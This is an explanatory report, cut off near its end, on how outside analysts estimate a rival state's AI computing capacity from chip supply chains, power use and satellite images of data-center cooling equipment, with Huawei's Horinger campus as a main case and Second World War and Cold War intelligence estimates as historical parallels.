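# Monitoring a Rival State's AI Program Through Data Centers, Power and Supply Chains

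## What a rival AI program exposes to outside observers

Monitoring a foreign AI program means estimating, from outside, how much computing power a country has for artificial intelligence, who uses it, and how capable the resulting systems are. Outsiders can attempt this because developing advanced AI now takes hundreds of thousands of chips, large buildings to house them, and as much electricity as a city uses. These leave traces, called signatures, such as chip shipments, rows of cooling fans, and plumes of vapor. Observing them without the state's consent or cooperation is called unilateral monitoring. Most of the published work concerns China, and American and independent analysts have done most of it. Signatures are much better evidence of what equipment a rival has than of how the rival uses it.

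### From chip factory to finished model

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known examples, and Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese one. Because chips differ a lot in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2023, with the same peak performance. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, does this by dividing a chip's peak operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a worldwide total of roughly 15 million H100e delivered to customers by late 2025.

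Analysts can estimate a factory's output from its equipment and from its supplies of memory and packaging, which every leading chip also needs. Finding out where the chips go is harder. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations) for a Chinese company acting as a proxy for Huawei, in breach of export restrictions. RAND puts the dies' combined computing power at about 1 million H100e. TSMC failed to identify the real customer because it did not carry out basic checks.

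Finished chips then cross borders, and customs records capture the legal trade. Smuggling is much harder to track. RAND wrote in May 2025 that smuggling estimates typically ran to tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an April 2026 estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. Some of the difference may be new smuggling, but a good part of it is probably that nobody had a decent count before. The top of the newer range is still more than five times the bottom.

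Data centers are harder to miss. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The heat has to go somewhere, and the equipment that removes it has to stand outdoors, which is why satellite images of cooling units give a reading of a building's power. Two measures of power recur in this work:

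- IT power is the electrical capacity serving the computing equipment, without cooling and other building loads. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, has about 286 megawatts (MW) of it.
- Peak PUE (for "power usage effectiveness") is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch's typical figure is around 1.3, so a site with 100 MW of IT power needs about 130 MW in all.

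A one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes. Building one can take a couple of years and several thousand construction workers, who could reveal details about it. Photographs of the building don't show the chips inside, so observers must nearly always infer their number and type.

The chips in a data center do two main kinds of work, training and inference. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and analysts measure it in total floating-point operations (FLOP). Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, on roughly 100,000 H100e. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do tasks. By Epoch's figures, a frontier model takes something like ten seconds to produce a 1,000-word response, and a popular service produces such responses for millions of people.

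The size of a training run follows from a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

Satellite images and sales figures help observers estimate the number of chips and their peak speed, but reveal almost nothing about how efficiently the chips run or how long they spend on one model. Epoch expects OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At that speed, all of Grok 4's training would take about 70 hours. An actual run would take longer because no real cluster sustains its peak speed, but it would still fill only a small part of a year. The same chips could spend the rest of the year training other models, running experiments or answering users, and satellite images would not show which.

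The finished model is the easiest part of the chain to examine if its developer releases it, because anyone can then test it. An unreleased model may leave no outward trace. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out that China also operates unreleased models, so the true gap with American models could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

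Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, is a further unknown. If a laboratory finds a training method that needs a third of the operations for the same result, it can do with about 33,000 chips what used to take 100,000, without any change in its buildings, imports or electricity bill. Such progress is one reason observers can't determine AI capability from an estimate of computing capacity alone.

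### Discovery, characterization and attribution

An announcement that a rival has a huge new AI data center usually combines three claims that need different evidence. Discovery is finding a site the observer did not know about. Characterization is estimating its size and activity. Attribution is establishing who uses it and for what. Analysts can be almost certain that a site exists and roughly right about its size while knowing almost nothing about its users.

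Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's Horinger campus about as closely as outsiders can. Satellite images show three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, on land that the builders cleared by demolishing villages. Huawei describes the site's servers in its own documentation, so the campus was never secret, and finding it is weak evidence of how well outsiders could find one that a government wanted to hide.

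Characterizing the site took more work. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution commercial images and counted cooling units. They excluded the northern zone because it had far too few for powerful AI chips, then estimated the 286 MW of IT power from the four remaining buildings, which had dense cooling. They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like condensed vapor above a cooling tower. Another shows colored "ghosts" around several fans, which indicates that the blades were turning when the satellite passed. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in operation, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

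Cottier and Bye could not see the chips themselves, so they estimated computing capacity from the site's power capacity. They took separate estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, assumed a four-month lag between sale and installation, and worked out which chips would have filled the racks when each building opened. They estimated that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. As a check, they compared this with Huawei's total sales. Horinger would have absorbed about 11% of all the 910C chips available by August 2026, which is plausible for a flagship site. But the check uses the same sales estimates, so it would not expose an error in them.

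That measurement is good enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times the capacity.

The evidence does not show who is using the campus. Huawei's documentation indicates that the servers are meant mainly for training large models and for inference, but not which of these they do here. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users and applications. Its 81,000 H100e is not far short of the roughly 100,000 that trained Grok 4, so a single developer using the whole campus could attempt a run in that class, though a slower one. If Huawei instead rents the chips in small lots to hundreds of companies, no such run is taking place there. The published images are consistent with both arrangements. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using a data center's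 computers, even after construction ends.

### Monitoring with and without consent

Inspectors working under a treaty would be in a much better position than outside observers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries that had agreed to limit AI could check on one another. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. New chips could report their location by measuring how long signals take to travel to servers around the world, although anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the result. Operators could keep registers of what their chips had computed, and a verifier could rerun part of the work to check that the registers were accurate. All of these methods depend on the host's cooperation at some point, so a state monitoring a rival on its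 own cannot use them.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, even under a treaty. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that developers will be able to spread a training run across many small facilities instead of using one large one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow and comparatively easy to watch. A unilateral observer can follow only part of this advice, because it can study factories and customs records, but tracking a particular chip inside the rival's territory requires access that only an agreement provides.

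Telling workloads apart by outward measures such as power consumption would probably be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. If inspectors with a legal right of entry would struggle to do this, satellite monitoring is unlikely to do much better.

They also observe that large training runs will probably happen in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts AI development, but that a cheater under a ban would more likely hide the work and scatter it. The public record so far comes mostly from companies that had reason to conceal where some of their chips came from, but much less reason to conceal their buildings. The methods used to measure those buildings may therefore work less well against a state that was hiding its data centers.

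### Who does the monitoring

Intelligence agencies presumably know more than anyone else, but they publish very little of what they know. The US government disclosed that it had requested $81.9 billion for its National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2027, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts nearly all the detail below that total in a classified annex. The public mostly sees conclusions. According to The Cipher Brief, the annual threat assessment of March 2026 ranked China as the most capable competitor in AI and said that Beijing aimed to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. ChinaTalk, after producing its own estimate of China's computing capacity, could only hope that the government secretly had a credible one too.

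Nearly all the evidence outsiders can check comes from research institutes such as Epoch and RAND, commercial satellite firms, and journalists. Unlike image analysts, reporters can interview local people. For CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, published in November 2026, they went to Inner Mongolia and talked to farmers about the data centers there. Public and secret work also overlap more than they appear to, because the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, is the main buyer of commercial satellite imagery for the intelligence agencies and the military. The Senate committee complains that the government spends too little on such imagery, and that the office's purchases are poorly matched to the needs of the agency responsible for geospatial intelligence.

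Having more secret information does not guarantee earlier warning. According to Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), many policymakers seemed to be caught completely off guard when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention in the United States, although some open sources had been pointing to its significance for months. Outsiders can't tell whether intelligence agencies missed that significance or reported it and nobody read the report.

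Guest was commenting on an instruction in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan called on the intelligence agencies to work with the Department of Energy, the White House and the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models to collect and distribute intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects" with possible national security implications. It also called for regular assessments of how AI adoption by rivals' military and security services compared with that of America's own, which is more a question of use than of chips.

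The tasking became broader in June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to prioritize collection and analysis on foreign AI policies and the whole "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines as ranging from chips, servers and cloud services to data, models and applications. The order names no country and sets no deadline, though most of the neighboring orders have one of 90 or 120 days. The memorandum's planned classified annex may contain more specific instructions.

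Section 709 of the intelligence bill that the Senate committee reported in August 2026 would require the Director to send the President and the intelligence committees a written analysis at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology. According to the committee's report, the analysis should cover the recipient's dealings with China, the technology's likely end uses, including military and surveillance uses, and the specific means by which the agencies would check that the buyer was complying with the license.

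## How states read secret industrial programs before AI

Intelligence analysts estimated the output of secret factories decades before anyone built an AI data center. Historians can now check some of those estimates against later evidence, which nobody outside China can yet do for estimates of China's AI program. Much of the record comes from analysts describing their own successes, so it probably overstates their accuracy. It still gives a fair idea of when this kind of inference works and of one way it can stop working.

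### Serial numbers on German tanks

German manufacturers in the Second World War stamped serial numbers on tanks, engines, gearboxes and tires to trace defects and manage spare parts. In early 1943 analysts at the American Embassy in London began using these numbers to estimate production. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) explains the method and compares its results with German records.

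Suppose that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an enemy captures five of them, numbered 14, 30, 47, 68 and 90. At least 90 tanks must exist, and there are probably some beyond the highest one captured. The spacing of the captured numbers suggests how many. Below 90 there are 85 numbers that the enemy has not seen, in five gaps that average 17. If the gap above 90 is about as long, the factory has made about 107 tanks. With m for the highest number and k for the number of tanks captured, the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1, so the estimated total N is:

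N = m + m/k − 1

In an example from the consultancy Statistical Consultants Ltd, ten numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 255, and the highest is 232. The formula gives an estimated total of 254.

This only works if the numbering starts at 1 and has no gaps, and if every tank is equally likely to be captured. German tank numbers had many gaps. Each manufacturer had its own bands of numbers and did not always use them up, and a new model always started in a new block of 100. To account for the gaps, the embassy's analysts looked at the last two digits. If the factories had filled every block, those digits would have been evenly spread, but 42% of the Mark II numbers fell in the bottom quarter of a block and only 10% in the top quarter. From this the analysts could estimate how much of each block the factories had used. They then checked the totals against engine serial numbers.

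Conventional intelligence estimates relied on prewar output, agents' reports and prisoner interrogations, and were much less accurate. The table compares estimates of monthly tank production.

| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | over 1,500 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | about 1,500 | 342 |

Retellings of the story, including Statistical Consultants', often give a statistical estimate of 246 tanks a month against a true figure of 245. But by Ruggles and Brodie's own numbers, the statistical estimate for June 1940 was almost 40% too high, though the conventional estimate was eight times the true figure. They say the secret reports on any given plant could support any figure, so analysts chose whichever one seemed reasonable to them.

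The method could also work with very little equipment. Shortly before D-Day, the Allies heard rumors that Germany was building large numbers of its new Panther tank. They had two Panthers, each with 48 rubber-tired wheels, and every tire carried its mold number. About 20 tires on one tank came from the same maker, and their highest mold number was 77, which implied that the maker had about 80 molds. British manufacturers knew how many tires a mold could produce. After allowing for replacement tires, the analysts estimated that Germany built 270 Panthers in February 1944. The true figure was 276. Such a close match must have been partly luck, because the calculation assumed that tank assembly kept pace with the full capacity of the molds.

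The Germans tried to hide who made each tank. After 1940 they replaced the makers' names with three-letter codes, but Krupp's Magdeburg plant filed its name off the old nameplate and stamped the code in its place. The Germans kept the serial numbers, probably because running a tank fleet without them would have been very difficult.

The failures are just as useful. Estimates of assault-gun production were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943, largely because field teams had neglected to record the guns' markings. For the V-1 flying bomb, the numbers on components implied that Germany made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, when it probably completed no more than 6,000. The components existed, but a shortage of sheet metal had delayed final assembly. An analyst who counts the dies for AI chips but not the memory and packaging they need could similarly overestimate the number of finished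 chips.

### Missing papers on nuclear fission

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. According to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flerov later noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own.

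He was right. Physicists had been discussing secrecy since the spring of 1939, when one group tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Withholding papers kept the technical content from foreign readers, but anyone who had been following the field could see that the papers were missing. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader Igor Kurchatov, said that the lack of any American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under development. JF Ptak Science Books quotes his account from Herbert York's *The Advisers*.

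A halt in publication is weak evidence on its own, though. Soviet research in nuclear physics had also stopped in 1941, because most of the physicists had moved to other war work. An American applying Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals could easily have inferred a bomb project that did not exist. Even a correct inference does not show where a project is, how large it is or how far it has got.

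Moscow had a much better source in its spies, who reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*. The government therefore had evidence of the project well before Flerov's letter. In September 1942, the State Committee of Defence's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* told the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. An archivist's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov credits both the scientists and the spies with prompting Stalin to act. Flerov's inference probably mattered less than the popular story suggests.

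### A photograph of the Urals power grid

By the 1950s the CIA knew that the Soviet Union had atomic plants in the Urals and wanted to know how much the plants could produce. At first, it could not observe them from the air. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes a plan to fly a B-25 bomber from Iran over the region and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier. Secretary of State Dean Acheson rejected the plan in December 1949.

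Electricity was another source of evidence. Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. The known Soviet plants did this by gaseous diffusion, which uses huge numbers of compressors to force uranium gas through porous barriers again and again. A plant's output is proportional to the power it consumes, so an analyst who knew the power supply could estimate the output.

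In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's electricity supply, showed his CIA colleague Henry Lowenhaupt a picture in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the Urals power system's control room in Sverdlovsk. The picture included a large wall diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations, but the censor had taped over the names and meters. *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's 1967 article in the CIA's classified journal, describes how Reeves worked out what the diagram meant.

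Reeves needed one station he could recognize. The Kama hydroelectric station had 24 small generators, so its panel had to be unusually long, and a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of its transmission line layout. He found a panel that matched. Soviet publications also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the South Urals power station. He followed those lines across the wall to identify the substation and the South Urals station, and could then tell that north was on the left and south on the right.

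He guessed that the dots on a power station's panel stood for generators. The South Urals panel had eight dots and the Mid-Urals panel five, which matched the number of generators a British delegation had seen at each station in 1957. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals later mentioned generator No. 9 at a station called Nizhnyaya Tura, whose panel had nine dots.

Some large substations on the diagram did not seem to serve any city. Reeves took these to be the atomic sites, among them the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk. But the magazine had cropped the photograph, and some of the lines were missing. The Soviet technical press had reported two lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, while the photograph showed only one reaching the city. The anniversary book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from Nizhnyaya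 Tura and got to Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk, so the line that supposedly supplied the city ended at the enrichment plant.

Photographs from camera balloons that had drifted over the region supplied other missing details. One showed that the power lines from Nizhnyaya Tura bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the station must have served the atomic sites. Reeves could now count the lines into Verkh Neyvinsk, seven at 110 kilovolts and three at 220, and calculate how much power they carried from the stations that fed them.

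In April 1959, after eight months of work, Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. That was about half of what the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge used, and a very large load for the region. A 1961 CIA report estimated the capacity of the whole Urals area at about 6,500 MW. Reeves recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

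A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk that July. Analysts concluded from the pictures that Reeves's figure was about 10% too high, which would make the true load roughly 900 MW. This was a good independent check, but it was still an American estimate rather than a Soviet meter reading. Clouds hid the plutonium site at Kyshtym, so analysts could not check his estimate of 150 MW there.

The Soviet censor had removed the labels but left the layout, presumably without imagining that a foreign engineer could match it to a hundred scraps from the technical press. Soviet planners were generally more careful. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, quotes a 1945 letter in which Kurchatov asked to move the first plutonium complex to a lakeside because steam from cooling towers would give away its position. Cooling the plant with lake water would eliminate the need for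 towers, but power lines were harder to eliminate.

### Centrifuges and the loss of the power signature

Reeves's result established how much electricity Verkh Neyvinsk used, but the CIA still did not know how much enriched uranium the plant produced. Bukharin reports that in 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering the Soviet diffusion plants, but was very unsure of their efficiency and therefore of their production. Output was proportional to power, but analysts needed to know the plants' efficiency to estimate output accurately. Differences in algorithmic efficiency make estimates of AI capability uncertain in the same way.

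The Soviets were also replacing diffusion with the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects toward the wall, and which needs far less electricity. A pilot centrifuge plant had started at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1957, a year before *Ogonëk* printed its photograph, and an industrial one was fully operational by 1964. In July of that year an American intelligence estimate judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion complex was so large. The analysts had measured the diffusion plants well enough, but relying on that measurement helped lead them to the wrong conclusion about centrifuges.

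According to an older edition of the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, while a modern centrifuge plant takes about 50. At those rates, centrifuges could do the work of a 1,000 MW diffusion plant with about 20 MW. Reeves's margin of error at Verkh Neyvinsk was 150 MW either way, so his estimate could have missed several centrifuge plants of that output.

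A centrifuge plant is as hard to find by its heat as by its electricity use. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that a diffusion plant needs about 10,000 watts per square meter, while a typical centrifuge plant needs about 160, comparable to a food services building. Infrared cameras can't distinguish a centrifuge plant from other buildings, and from outside it may look like any other industrial building. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes, and what does escape can't be detected more than a few kilometers away. An inspector could use such leaks to confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but not to search a country.

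States could still learn about secret programs from people who had worked on them. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, met American intelligence agents after his release in 1956 and later repeated his work at the University of Virginia. American officials therefore knew that the Soviets had studied centrifuges, but not that they were building them on an industrial scale. When Zippe patented a design in the West, Soviet officials considered it their own but did not object, because a complaint would have suggested that they were using it. Secrecy also kept them from patenting it abroad. Foreign readers could notice the missing fission papers, but they had no way to notice this silence.

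Iran kept its centrifuge program secret for more than 15 years. It came to light in August 2002 through non-government sources.

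## Satellite images of construction and cooling equipment

Centrifuges made uranium enrichment easier to hide by cutting the electricity it needed, but no comparable change has happened with AI chips so far. They still turn huge amounts of electricity into heat, and the fans that remove it can usually be counted in a good satellite image. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate computing capacity from such a count and reports some mistakes made in the process. The method works fairly well for estimating the power capacity of a known site, but less well for estimating the chips inside. Images alone are a poor way to find unreported sites.

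### From a candidate site to a power estimate

Most candidate sites come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. These leads can be vague. For example, Epoch AI first heard of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, and then read that some of them were in Madison County. Its analysts searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found some likely buildings, which they recognized by their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana. When the analysts can't determine a location from images, they look for documents that give an address.

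Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels about ten meters across, are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting cooling fans requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less, so analysts buy images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor.

From above, a data center can look a lot like a warehouse or a factory. Analysts tell them apart by a combination of equipment:

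- Cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, and the fans sometimes look like dark holes.
- Backup generators, which mostly burn diesel, are plain rectangular units in a row along the building.
- Substations connect the site to the grid. In the United States they usually look like gray slabs with boxes and cables on top. In China they are often inside a rectangular building, with only the cables showing.

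Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. The buildings may not be networked together, so a site's total capacity may not be usable as a single computer.

Analysts can roughly estimate a site's power from its generators or its substations. Operators often install enough generators to cover the whole peak load, but some of the largest AI sites have much less generator capacity. Cooling equipment is the main evidence because analysts often have little other information about power, as Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

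The analysts first identify the type of cooling. An evaporative cooling tower removes heat by letting some of its water evaporate, while an air-cooled chiller blows air across coils and needs many more fans for the same job. They then count the units and the fans, and measure the fans' diameter and each unit's floor area. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model gives a unit's capacity from these visible features. The rest is arithmetic:

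cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power supplies and lights also give off heat, so a site needs more cooling capacity than its IT power, though less than its total facility power. Analysts therefore divide cooling capacity by the cooling overhead to estimate IT power. Unless they have better evidence, they assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

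### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses these figures to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document makes it possible to calculate the same figure without looking at the fans. It states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", and one such ton is 4,396 watts of heat:

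144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. The cooling overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE, which is 1.2 by default for Google, so this much cooling could serve 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole campus at 237 MW.

The match is impressive, but it only confirms the estimate of cooling capacity from the fans. The permit states how much heat the towers can remove, and Google may well have installed more cooling than its computers need.

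### From power to chips

To get from IT power to a number of chips, Epoch AI divides by the power that each chip takes up, including its share of everything around it:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, the analysts use 1.74 for the two factors together. A chip rated at 1,000 watts then takes up 1,740 watts of IT power, and a 100 MW site can hold about 57,000 of them. The last step converts the chips to H100-equivalents:

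H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The formulas need a chip type, which the images don't show. If the company hasn't disclosed it, the analysts work out which chips the site's owner was buying about three months before each building opened. They assume a mix of the sixth and seventh generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft building that was running by mid-2025. The purchases are estimates too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), a separate document on chip ownership, estimates the big cloud companies' purchases of Nvidia chips by combining Nvidia's disclosures about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and figures for capital spending.

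Misidentifying the chip generation can easily distort an estimate of computing capacity more than miscounting the cooling fans. At Omaha, Epoch AI expects IT power to rise by two thirds, to 395 MW, by the third quarter of 2028, and computing capacity to rise by a factor of 4.5, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e. An analyst who saw only the new cooling equipment and assumed that the chips were the same as before would miss most of the increase in computing capacity.

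Sometimes a company reveals how many chips it has installed. The analysts can then calculate the IT power directly by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and by 1.14. They trust this figure more than the cooling estimate and use it as a check.

### Errors in the power estimates

The specifications of cooling products suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how fast the operator runs the fans. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model's estimates almost exactly matched it. Where it had some other figure for comparison, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

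These comparisons are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they appear. The analysts adjusted the model after seeing the reference data, and the largest error was bigger before they did. A model usually does well on the cases used to tune it. Some of the reference figures are also estimates, such as IT power that the analysts calculated from chip counts.

Epoch claims that, overall, 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish news article, gives a slightly wider range of 66% to 150% for an earlier version. For an estimate of 170 MW, a factor of 1.4 means a range of about 121 to 238 MW, and one estimate in five would be further off. Charles Reeves claimed a margin of only 15% for the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, but he spent eight months on it, whereas Epoch's analysts have dozens of sites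 to cover.

Using several sources together can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, the analysts had six sources, including direct reports of the power capacity and their own calculations based on cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and the analysts judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove far more heat for their size, and estimated the power use at 1.5 GW. They realized that something was wrong because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power. An estimate only 50% too high would have looked reasonable and might still be in the database.

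The cooling method doesn't work at all on some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, called Trainium. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space, which is likely but not certain enough to rely on.

### Huawei's buildings at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger county, Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works in China, though no outsider can check the result. *Mapping China's inland data centers*, from the newsletter sinocities, dates the start of data center construction in the county to 2011, when China Telecom began work there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks Huawei's construction building by building. The totals in the table are cumulative.

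| Date | Event | IT power | Computing capacity | Main evidence for the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing starts | 0 | 0 | Images, official ceremony |
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e | Images of turning fans |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e | Images of turning fans and parked cars |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | Images of turning fans |
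| December 2026 | Building 2 expected to run | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e | Local government announcement |
| February 2028 | Building 6 expected to run | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e | Reported chip capacity, earlier construction times |

Nearly all the evidence for what Huawei has built so far comes from images. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so colored ghost images appear around turning fans. In March 2026, Building 4 already had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapor was visible. The analysts didn't count it as fully operational until May, when the fans were turning and cars stood in front of it.

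The dates are approximate because most of them are when an image was taken. Epoch had only seven high-resolution images of the campus. Building 1 was structurally complete in February 2025, and the next evidence about its fans is from June, so the building could have started running months before the date in the table.

Turning fans also don't show how many racks have chips in them. To estimate this, the analysts used a reported Chinese figure of about 76% rack occupancy for the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone. This adjustment explains why power figures for the campus differ. Cottier and Bye's 286 MW is the IT power that the cooling of four buildings could support. Multiplying it by 0.76 gives 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects once all four are running. Huawei's racks may be fuller or emptier than the zone's average. If they were completely full, the three buildings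 running in August would hold about 107,000 H100e rather than 81,000.

Both forecasts also depend on Chinese disclosures. A local government announced in September 2026 that Building 2 had passed a "completion acceptance filing", and the analysts allowed another three months for Huawei to install the servers. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 AI processors from Huawei's new Ascend 950 series, and the analysts again multiplied the reported number by 76%. The building would raise the campus's IT power by 62% but its computing capacity by only 36%. At Omaha, by contrast, computing capacity grows much faster than power, so extra cooling equipment is a poor guide even to how fast a rival is gaining computing capacity.

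Epoch AI estimates the site's cost at $6.4 billion by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, the same rate it uses for every site in the world. The cost estimate comes from neither images nor Chinese sources, and it reveals very little about what Huawei paid.

A Spanish news article, Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, says the Horinger estimate was made without official data, which is wrong given the occupancy rate and the completion filing. The article also reports two cross-checks on the 286 MW estimate, 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. The highest of the three figures is about a third above the lowest, a spread similar to the one at Abilene. Neither check helps identify the type of chip, which is inferred from estimates of Huawei's sales. That is a large part of why Cottier and Bye's interval for computing capacity is much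 wider than the usual error for power.

### Announcements and images in Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images are most useful for checking a specific claim about a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared such claims with images of two sites. The analyst who made the comparison had also worked on Epoch's database.

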